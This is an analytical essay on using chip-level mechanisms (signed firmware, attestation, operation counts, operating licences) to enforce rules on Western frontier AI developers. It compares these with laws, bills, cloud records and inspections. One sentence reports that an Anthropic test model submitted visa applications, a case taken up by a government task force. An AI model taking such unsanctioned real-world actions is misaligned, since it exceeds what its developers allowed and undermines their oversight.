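# Using chip-level controls to enforce rules on Western frontier AI developers

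## Chips, frontier developers and the question of enforcement at home

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a secured function, in a chip or in the low-level software that controls it, that reports on, verifies or restricts the chip's use. Since 2023 researchers, and lately some members of the US Congress, have proposed such functions for AI accelerators, the data-centre processors on which companies train and run AI models. Governments could use them to learn how much computing a company has done, to make a large training project wait for permission, or to shut chips off. Most of the debate has been about how to keep restricted chips out of China and make smuggled ones useless. But China makes a growing share of its own chips, and those won't include functions ordered by Western governments. The United States and its allies could still use such functions to enforce their own rules on AI developers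 at home, though this use has had much less attention.

### What it takes to make a frontier model

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, performs large numbers of the simple arithmetic operations that make up machine learning. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a standard unit of computing power, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training, used this rate in its estimates.

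A trained model consists of weights, which are learned numbers, billions of them or more. In a training run, the developer starts from random weights, feeds in text or other data, computes how each weight should shift to make the output slightly better, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The run's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A single H100 at full speed would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many operations. A hundred thousand H100s would need under twelve days at full speed, but rather longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

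Chips training a large model wait for one another because the model does not fit into one chip's memory. The developer splits the weights across many chips, which exchange results after every step. This requires very fast links, which data-centre accelerators have and gaming cards mostly lack. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, typically use more than 100,000 H100s or similar chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Only a handful of companies operate on that scale, each at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over a decade.

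Running a finished model is much less demanding than training one. The weights stay fixed, the user's request passes through them once for each piece of the answer, and the chips exchange far less data. A company with millions of users still needs many chips to serve them all, but one copy of a model needs few. Weights are stored as a file, so someone with access and enough storage space can steal a frontier model, whereas making one takes a large industrial plant that is hard to hide. Shavit points out that once a forbidden training run has produced weights, people can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

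### Few designers, few owners

Data and algorithms spread as easily as weights do, but chips are physical objects, and very few companies make high-end AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues name TSMC of Taiwan for fabrication, Nvidia for design, and the Dutch firm ASML among the makers of the production machines, most of them in countries allied with the United States. High-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

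Nvidia shipped computing power equivalent to 2.96 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, about 65% of the total in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000 and Amazon with 221,000. Huawei, the only Chinese firm in the comparison, shipped 132,000, or roughly 3%. A mandate on the four American designers would have covered almost all of the computing power counted, apart from Huawei's.

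Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned about a quarter, and Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

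However, frontier developers often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute had access to less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, though OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding faster than the industry as a whole. A mechanism in every accelerator would therefore also be in the chips of companies that recommend videos, model proteins or rent out servers, and that will never train a frontier model. Any loss of speed, reliability or privacy for these companies should be counted among the mechanism's drawbacks.

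### A key, signed firmware and attestation

Nearly every proposed mechanism relies on a secret key that the chipmaker fixes in each chip during manufacture, in a form that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chipmaker also records the matching public key. With public-key cryptography, the chip can use its secret key to sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures but cannot forge them. This lets the chip prove its identity.

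The next element is control over firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and governs its basic functions. The chipmaker signs every version it releases. At startup, the chip checks the signature and loads only firmware that is signed and unaltered, so an owner cannot remove a function by writing a version without it. But firmware from before the function existed still has a valid signature, so Shavit adds rollback protection, which prevents the chip from returning to an earlier version.

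Attestation lets a regulator, or anyone else entitled to ask, check from outside which firmware a chip is running. The regulator sends the chip a random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, signs the fingerprint together with the number, and sends back the result. A valid signature proves that a particular genuine chip answered, and the random number proves that the answer is not a recording of an earlier one. The regulator can identify the firmware from the fingerprint. If that firmware counts operations, the chip can sign the count in the same way.

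The iPhone works in a similar way. Its security module, the Secure Enclave, lets the phone run only firmware and operating systems signed by Apple, even though the customer owns the phone. This keeps out unapproved applications and makes the phone less attractive to thieves. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers it as a model of good design. Nvidia has also used signed firmware, to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs.

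The H100 already has all three parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), citing a RAND Corporation report, describes keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that verifies signed firmware, and attestation reports that a neighbouring processor checks. Nvidia built these to protect customers' data on shared machines. They don't enforce any rules about AI, and no regulator receives the reports. For enforcement purposes, the H100 is therefore an ungoverned chip, since a governed chip would have a working mechanism under a regulator's authority.

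One weakness of chip-level controls is that commercial security features generally do not withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. Shavit acknowledges this about the monitoring proposal, which relies on inspectors to find the physical damage that such attacks usually leave. A second weakness is that outsiders who trust the firmware are trusting the chipmaker that signs it. Google both designs TPUs and trains frontier models on them, so a regulator would gain little by accepting Google's signature on its own firmware unless someone independent had examined the code first.

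### How the idea turned towards export control

Shavit's March 2023 paper included domestic regulation from the start. It describes a "Verifier" who wants to know whether a "Prover" has broken a rule on large training runs. The Verifier could be a government overseeing companies within its borders, or a state checking another state under a treaty. In outline, chips would occasionally save traces of the models they train, developers would keep matching records, and governments would track who owns the chips. The rules could require developers to report large runs or get prior approval, or could limit certain kinds of training data.

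In October 2023 the US government took two steps that suggested different uses for chip-level controls, one domestic and one for exports. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs, a domestic rule that chips might help to check. The Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip sales to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), and asked industry for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities. Chips with such features might then be exempt from the export controls, which would give chipmakers a commercial reason to build them in.

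The reports of January 2024 followed that lead. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip, which would stop the chip from working without current firmware and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence. The licence would be a signed, expiring permission from the manufacturer or a regulator. The report called export control an especially promising near-term use and listed rules on large-scale training among later uses, with credible reporting of large training runs as an example. RAND's report, published ten days later, also focused on export control, and its subtitle refers to technical solutions to exempt items from two export-control categories. Other work still considered international agreements. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" that states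 could use to govern AI jointly.

President Trump's administration revoked Order 14110, and with it the domestic rule, in January 2025, while chip smuggling stayed in the news. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, covers only a chip's location. As drafted, it would accept facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself, so it might not require new hardware functions. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff told him privately they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026), but Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Early in December 2026, the last senator whose consent was needed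 agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

### The question without China

The export-control case weakens as Chinese buyers turn to Chinese chips. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre accelerators fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments there dropped 44% in a year, to 678,000 chips, and nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC follows shipped more than before, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). But *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*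 (Li, 2026) notes that Nvidia still dominates the training of frontier models in China. Even so, a policy that takes years to reach the hardware should assume that Chinese developers will be able to do without Western chips.

If the United States and its allies required a mechanism in every AI chip designed or sold under their law, the requirement would cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, wherever they were made. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's design unit would fall outside it when sold and used in China. Would the mechanism still help regulators enforce rules on developers within their own jurisdiction enough to justify its cost and the new dangers it brings?

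Unlike a smuggler, a frontier developer in California has a known address, landlords, auditors and several thousand employees who might talk, and it has a great deal to lose in court. It resembles what Shavit calls a covert adversary, one that will break a rule only if it can go on looking compliant. A chip that shows signs of tampering may therefore be secure enough for domestic enforcement, whereas export control would call for one that resists tampering altogether. But subpoenas, cloud billing records and inspectors also work best on this kind of company. Chip-level controls would therefore add less at home, which makes them harder to justify there than as export controls on China, even though they are technically easier.

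The difficulty depends on what the chip-level controls are used for. One use is checking compute reports. Laws that set compute thresholds rely on developers' own figures, and Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical check on them. Governed chips could supply signed counts of operations for a regulator to compare with the report. How useful this would be depends on whether a developer could misstate its compute, accidentally or deliberately, without its other records revealing it.

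Enforcing training licences requires more of the hardware. A training licence is a regulator's legal permission for a particular training run, and it doesn't have to involve the chips. If the chips also needed operating licences, the regulator could withhold those, and an unapproved run would slow or stop instead of leading to a lawsuit after the model had been trained. Stopping the run would matter most if training itself were dangerous or the finished weights were likely to leak. However, this system would also give an authority the power to halt a data centre, and would create keys that attackers would want to steal.

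When weights are stolen, the developer is the victim and has good reason to cooperate against the thief, who may be a foreign intelligence service. Chips might keep weights encrypted except inside approved hardware, or refuse to run a model without authorisation. Neither measure stops a thief who has a readable copy and chips without these controls, so China's absence matters most in this case.

For any of these uses, the mechanism is worth having only if there is a rule to enforce and a breach would involve something a chip can measure or prevent. The regulator must also be unable to get the same assurance sooner or more cheaply from paperwork and visits. Nearly all the compute within a developer's reach has to be governed, or the developer will move the forbidden run to older machines. Finally, a good part of the danger has to come from what Western developers do. A licence that prevents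 an accident during a reckless training run in Texas, for example, does some good regardless of what Chinese developers do. But a licence does little to stop criminals from misusing a capability that Chinese developers already give away in freely downloadable models.

Changes in AI development could also make chip-level controls pointless. Shavit says the scheme is useful only if the most advanced models continue to require large-scale training. If small clusters or better algorithms sufficed, monitoring chips would no longer be a reliable way to detect the development of such models. The controls may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop fully, and that chips carrying them would take another four years to become widespread. At the slower pace, a programme begun at the end of 2026 would reach wide coverage around the end of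 2034.

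## The rules to be enforced and the facts each one needs

As of December 2026, the binding rules on frontier developers in the United States are state laws. Congress is considering several serious bills but has passed no statute, and the White House influences releases through an executive order, an accord with company chiefs and a task force. The European Union has had binding rules since 2025. To enforce any of these, a regulator has to establish facts such as how much compute a developer used, whether a training run has begun, whether a model is on the market, or whether the company obeyed an order. Chips can help establish only the facts that are reflected in the computation they perform.

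### The laws in force

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights and the hardware that holds them. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. It can also demand documents or access to a model for its own tests.

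*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) mistakenly gives this threshold in operations per second. The threshold is a total number of operations, so a regulator checking it on the hardware would need a running count kept for months across many thousands of chips.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and normally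 send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. It uses the same 10^26 threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also enacted a law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three laws and finds that all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

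In California and New York, then, compute matters mainly for determining which developers the law covers. The leading developers have almost certainly passed 10^26 FLOP, and they publish frameworks on the assumption that the law applies to them. California regulators don't need a signed count from a chip to know that SB 53 covers OpenAI. A count would be more useful for companies near the threshold, and there are probably more of those near the EU's lower threshold.

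### The federal reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closer to a rule that chips could check. Its reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP fell to 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies also had to report the location and size of any computing cluster with very fast internal links and a theoretical speed above 10^20 FLOP per second (roughly 100,000 H100s). A chip with suitable firmware could provide much of this information by reporting its operations and its links to other chips. But the order also required reports on who possessed the weights and what the developer had found in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, and chips can provide little information about either.

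The Commerce Department began collecting reports by late January 2024, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the legal research institute LawAI. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked the order, and no federal rule has since required developers to report their training compute.

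### What the White House requires without a statute

Administration officials had dismissed national-security worries about AI for months, but they reversed themselves after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, whose hacking abilities had no precedent (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to a new model before public release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline, and prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

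Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Because the order covers models based on what they can do, a count of operations would not determine whether it covers a given model.

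Since June the administration has gone further than its own order. Rep. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. In September AI chief executives signed an accord with Trump, who has called it "morally binding". In December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) treated approval before release as the administration's existing approach, which a new Senate bill would put into law. That approach is hard to reconcile with a written ban on preclearance. The most likely explanation is that developers wait for the government's agreement because they signed the accord and have seen that Commerce will act against a release it dislikes.

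A task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, is supposed to work out a more settled approach. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders have told companies they won't tolerate late notification. They did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, but the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

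These demands are not about compute. The SI Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The chips running that model do the same kind of arithmetic whether it is submitting a visa application or writing a poem.

### The bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues describe three federal proposals from late 2026. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

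The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, prescribes the least. Its July version, H.R. 9925, was a joint effort with the Republican Jay Obernolte, whose office says it tied coverage to a company's investment in AI research and development, a figure accountants would establish. The text, published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), defined catastrophic risk partly by its scale: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that developers would still decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. Trahan's revision lets the government block such a model. It relies on independent organisations to verify safety and sets no binding federal standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

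The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would create a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer could apparently complete the training run before getting approval, so a chip operating licence that stopped unapproved runs would enforce something the bill does not require.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strictest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, also lists civil penalties and an emergency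 authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

SAFE also contains the provision that chips would be best suited to enforce. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models, require a developer to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest of those inputs to measure. CAISI could also require a stated level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The emergency halt orders would be available almost at once, but most other duties would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait, though it is far shorter than any published estimate of how long it would take to get governed chips into wide use.

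Only the Ban Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538, would require developers to get permission before doing any work on advanced AI. Its main backers are Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the permits and define "advanced" by a threshold it could adjust as the technology changed. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison. The bill's permit rule is the most suitable one for chips to enforce, but the access it grants would also let inspectors monitor training runs on site, which is the best alternative to chip-level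 controls.

Several other proposals concern compute or shutdown. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A bipartisan "kill switch" bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

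Any bill still pending when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with a Democratic majority.

### Which of these facts a chip could observe

The table assumes that all of the developer's chips are governed and that their firmware can count operations and sign the result. Few if any chips in use today meet that description.

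| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Fact the regulator must establish | Could a chip observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, threshold | Law | More than 10^25 FLOP went into the model | Mostly |
| EU AI Act, duties above the threshold | Law | Developer tested the model, reported incidents and protected the weights | No, apart from some protection of weights |
| California SB 53 | Law | Compute above 10^26 FLOP; revenue; framework followed; incidents reported | Only the compute |
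| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Only the compute |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Training compute; cluster size and location; test results | Compute and cluster size; location roughly |
| June 2026 executive order | In force, voluntary for developers | Model's score on a classified cyber test; early access for the government | No |
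| White House release approval | Executive practice | Approval came before release | No |
| SI Force demands | Executive practice | Developer hired an auditor and reported incidents promptly | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | Outside verifiers assessed the model; a blocked model stayed off the market | No |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval came before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act, tests and oversight | Discussion draft | Model met the standards before use; people supervised the work | No |
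| SAFE AI Act, bounds on inputs | Discussion draft | Developer stayed within its limits | Yes, if the limit is on compute |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency halt | Discussion draft | Company stopped the model | Partly |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Bill | No work on advanced AI began without a permit | Partly, for large training runs |
| Lieu–Moran kill-switch bill | Bill | Company shut the model down | Partly |
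| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Compute above the threshold; model submitted for testing | Only the compute |

Chip-level controls are poorly suited to enforcing rules on release, because release is a business decision and the same chips, holding the same weights, can serve both employees and paying customers. The regulator can also learn of a public release from the news. Internal use, which SAFE would cover, is harder to see from outside. A chip might show that a certain model was running, if the firmware could recognise the weights, but the regulator would still need company records or the on-site evaluators to learn what the work was for.

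Chips could help verify test results. If a chip attested to its workload, a developer could prove that a particular test had run on a particular set of weights. That would stop the developer from submitting a less dangerous model for evaluation than the one it planned to sell. Evaluators would still have to judge whether the test was a good one.

To enforce a halt order, the regulator would need to know the status of every chip the developer could use, because a model can move to other chips within hours. A chip can sign a statement that it has stopped or is busy with something else, but the regulator would also have to account for rented chips and older ones that can't sign such statements. To enforce a permit requirement for training, the regulator would need to know what a job is for. Chips could detect that thousands of them had started working closely together, but the regulator would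 still have to determine whether they were training a frontier model or running a weather simulation.

None of the enacted laws in the table requires a function built into a chip. The sponsors' announcements and the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mention no such requirement in the three main bills either. They describe auditors, evaluators, approvals and orders. The Chip Security Act covers hardware, but only the location of chips. An earlier model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, included hardware monitoring, according to Zvi's *RTFB*. SAFE's power over inputs might let CAISI ask for signed compute figures as proof of compliance, but reading it as a power to tell Nvidia how to design a chip would be a stretch.

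### What existing statutes would allow

Congress could very probably require AI chips to include a function through ordinary legislation, since it has wide power over interstate and foreign commerce. The executive branch has much less authority. LawAI examined whether existing laws would let the government track and license chips, training and the spread of models. It concluded that they would not, although it found several statutes that would support parts of such a regime.

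Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 of the Act lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". LawAI considers the published objections to this use legally weak, but points out that officials had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of an industry, so a permanent duty to report in peacetime was unusual. The section could support a demand for compute figures, and perhaps for signed figures from chips that can already produce them. It does not obviously allow the government to make a company build new hardware.

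Title I of the same law comes closest to providing a legal basis for a training licence. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the government could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met its licensing conditions, or order other companies to prioritise different work over a dangerous model. LawAI says this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law and thinks it unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, not even Biden during the Covid-19 pandemic. Most of the Act, including Title I and Section 705, was due to expire in September 2025, so using either provision depends on renewal by Congress.

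Section 708, on voluntary agreements, has no expiry date. It protects companies from antitrust suits when they act together under a plan the president has approved. LawAI suggests that companies could use it to agree on how fast training runs should grow. Chips might help verify such an agreement. Companies that had promised to stay below a limit would want proof that their rivals were doing the same, which would give them a reason to accept the hardware without a mandate.

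Export controls are a less direct route. The Commerce Department can require a licence to export a chip, and could presumably grant it only if the chip had a certain hardware function. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas needs no export licence. But if chipmakers found it cheaper to build one version for every market, chips in American data centres would have the function too, though it might be switched off.

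The same controls apply more directly to finished models. LawAI explains that "export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. A public AI service has foreign users from its first day, which may be how Commerce was able to act against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But the controls generally do not apply to software that its makers have published for anyone to use, which is a large gap. They also govern who may have access to a model, and give the government no evident power over a training run conducted by American staff on American soil.

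The government could also attach conditions to its spending. LawAI lists conditions on federal funding among the more promising authorities, and an agency that buys computing power could require governed chips. This would suit a trial of the technology, but it would bind only the companies that took federal money.

### Constitutional objections

A chip mandate or training licence based on one of these older statutes would face an objection under the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance. The power to decide who may train frontier models would surely qualify. A new statute that plainly granted the power would remove the objection, and this is the best legal reason to wait for Congress.

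A licence to train would still raise a First Amendment problem. Federal appeals courts have treated computer source code as expression, and American courts are very hostile to rules that make people get permission before they speak. A developer could argue that training a language model is part of producing speech. The government would answer that it is regulating what the model can do, such as break into computers, and not any idea the model expresses. Courts have accepted similar arguments about software that defeats copy protection. Weights are a list of numbers that no person can read, so the case for protecting them is weaker than for source code, but whether the First Amendment covers them remains an open question. A duty to report compute to a regulator in confidence would be much easier to defend.

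Continuous reports from a company's own machines also look like a search, so they raise a Fourth Amendment question. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected drivers' challenge to a similar requirement, a federal rule that most long-haul trucks carry an electronic device to log driving hours. The court relied on an exception for industries that the government has long regulated closely. AI is not yet such an industry, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court counted only four that it had recognised. Outside the exception, a business must normally have a chance to contest a demand for its records before it complies. A chip that kept its count private and released it on a formal request would therefore be legally safer than one that reported continuously.

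Bernabei and colleagues recommend that firmware collect only limited information, such as whether a run has passed a compute threshold and snapshots of the weights. The threshold check is modest, but the snapshots would put copies of a developer's most valuable secret into a monitoring system, which would invite a claim for compensation and attempts at theft.

In 2016, the FBI wanted Apple to help it get into the iPhone of a suspected terrorist in San Bernardino. Apple refused and challenged the demand. The FBI then paid someone else to break into the phone, so no court decided whether the government could force a company to weaken its own product's security. Nvidia or Google could raise the same question if an agency ordered them to sign new firmware and no specific statute authorized the order.

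Shutting down a data centre takes away the use of very expensive property, so the Fifth Amendment requires due process. In an emergency, regulators can act before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that closed dangerous mines at once, because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. SAFE's emergency halt orders could follow this model. An operating licence that expires by default fits it less well, because the chips would stop if the regulator did nothing, and the company would have no order to appeal.

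## What chips add to law, cloud records and inspections

Even where a chip could detect the fact that a rule depends on, a regulator may be able to learn it more easily through subpoenas, suppliers' records or inspections. Chip-level controls are worth having for domestic enforcement only where these ordinary means are not enough.

### Few companies, many witnesses

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. They would regulate the firms themselves, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, instead of tying the rules to the compute used for a particular model. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company might try to stay below that figure by splitting its spending among subsidiaries.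 But courts and bank regulators already have tests for whether companies are under common control, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be particularly obvious in such a small group.

Much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want a regulator to examine leaves no trace on a chip. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet staff who could sabotage its systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that is supposed to catch such failures. They leave open how strict the rules should be. Even the strictest model they mention, nuclear power regulation, relies on people and paperwork for its site licences, continuous inspections and security clearances.

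Penalties have to be large enough to deter violations. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 1% of the cost of a typical frontier training run, so a company that cared only about money could treat it as a fee. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $12 billion for a company with revenue of $400 billion. Legislators can raise a fine with a short amendment, while adding a new function to chips takes years. Developers already adapt their practice to the law. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU's AI Act and, unlike the company's older safety policy, uses the compute thresholds in legislation.

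To keep a training run secret, a company would also need the engineers who wrote the code, the technicians who kept the cluster running and the managers who approved the cost to stay silent. Any of them could report it to the regulator, and SB 53 protects some employees who do. A court could later order the company to hand over their messages.

### What cloud providers and inspectors can supply

A developer that rents its chips leaves another set of records with the cloud provider. For billing, the provider logs which accelerators the customer used, for how long and how they were connected. It also measures power and network traffic. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 70 million H100-hours if the chips average 40% of their full speed, which would cost the customer about $140 million at $2 an hour. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning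 at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

Under customer checks, which banks call "know your customer" rules, a cloud provider would find out who is behind an account and what they want the computing for. A customer can get round the checks by spreading the work over several providers. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have hidden that run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Splitting work this way is a serious problem when the regulator doesn't know whom to look for, but the regulator can ask every large provider about a known frontier developer.

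Providers can also use software that guesses, from a job's power and network use, whether it is AI training. In tests on ten model architectures, the software was right 95% of the time, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. If a customer breaks the rules, the provider can suspend the account, as cloud companies routinely do for other reasons.

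Inspectors can count machines, read logs and question staff. Ansari finds no technical obstacle to this, only a shortage of labour, and notes that visits do not provide continuous monitoring. A regulator overseeing a handful of developers with a limited number of very large sites could station inspectors there permanently, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at every operating nuclear power plant.

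### Ansari's comparison of 20 mechanisms

Ansari's April 2026 study compares these ordinary tools with functions built into chips. Ansari reviewed proposals published since 2022, merged overlapping ones to get 20 mechanisms, and rated how ready each one is. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists. "Near-term" mechanisms still need engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that nobody has a clear way to build it. Where published views differed, Ansari chose the more cautious level. Ansari also rated how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, a deal between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary self-regulation. The table lists six of the 20 mechanisms.

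| Mechanism | Readiness | Fit for domestic rules | Fit for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Currently deployable | Strong | Limited |
| Cutting off a cloud customer | Currently deployable | Strong | Limited |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | With caveats | Strong |
| Chip attestation of workloads | Requires R&D | Strong | With caveats |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | With caveats | Strong |
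| Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D | Limited | Strong |

Ansari concludes that domestic regulation can work with cloud records, customer checks, workload classification and the power to cut customers off. The low domestic rating for off-switches makes sense because if a US company locked out federal inspectors, marshals would soon arrive with a warrant. No court can compel a state that has broken a treaty to let inspectors across its border.

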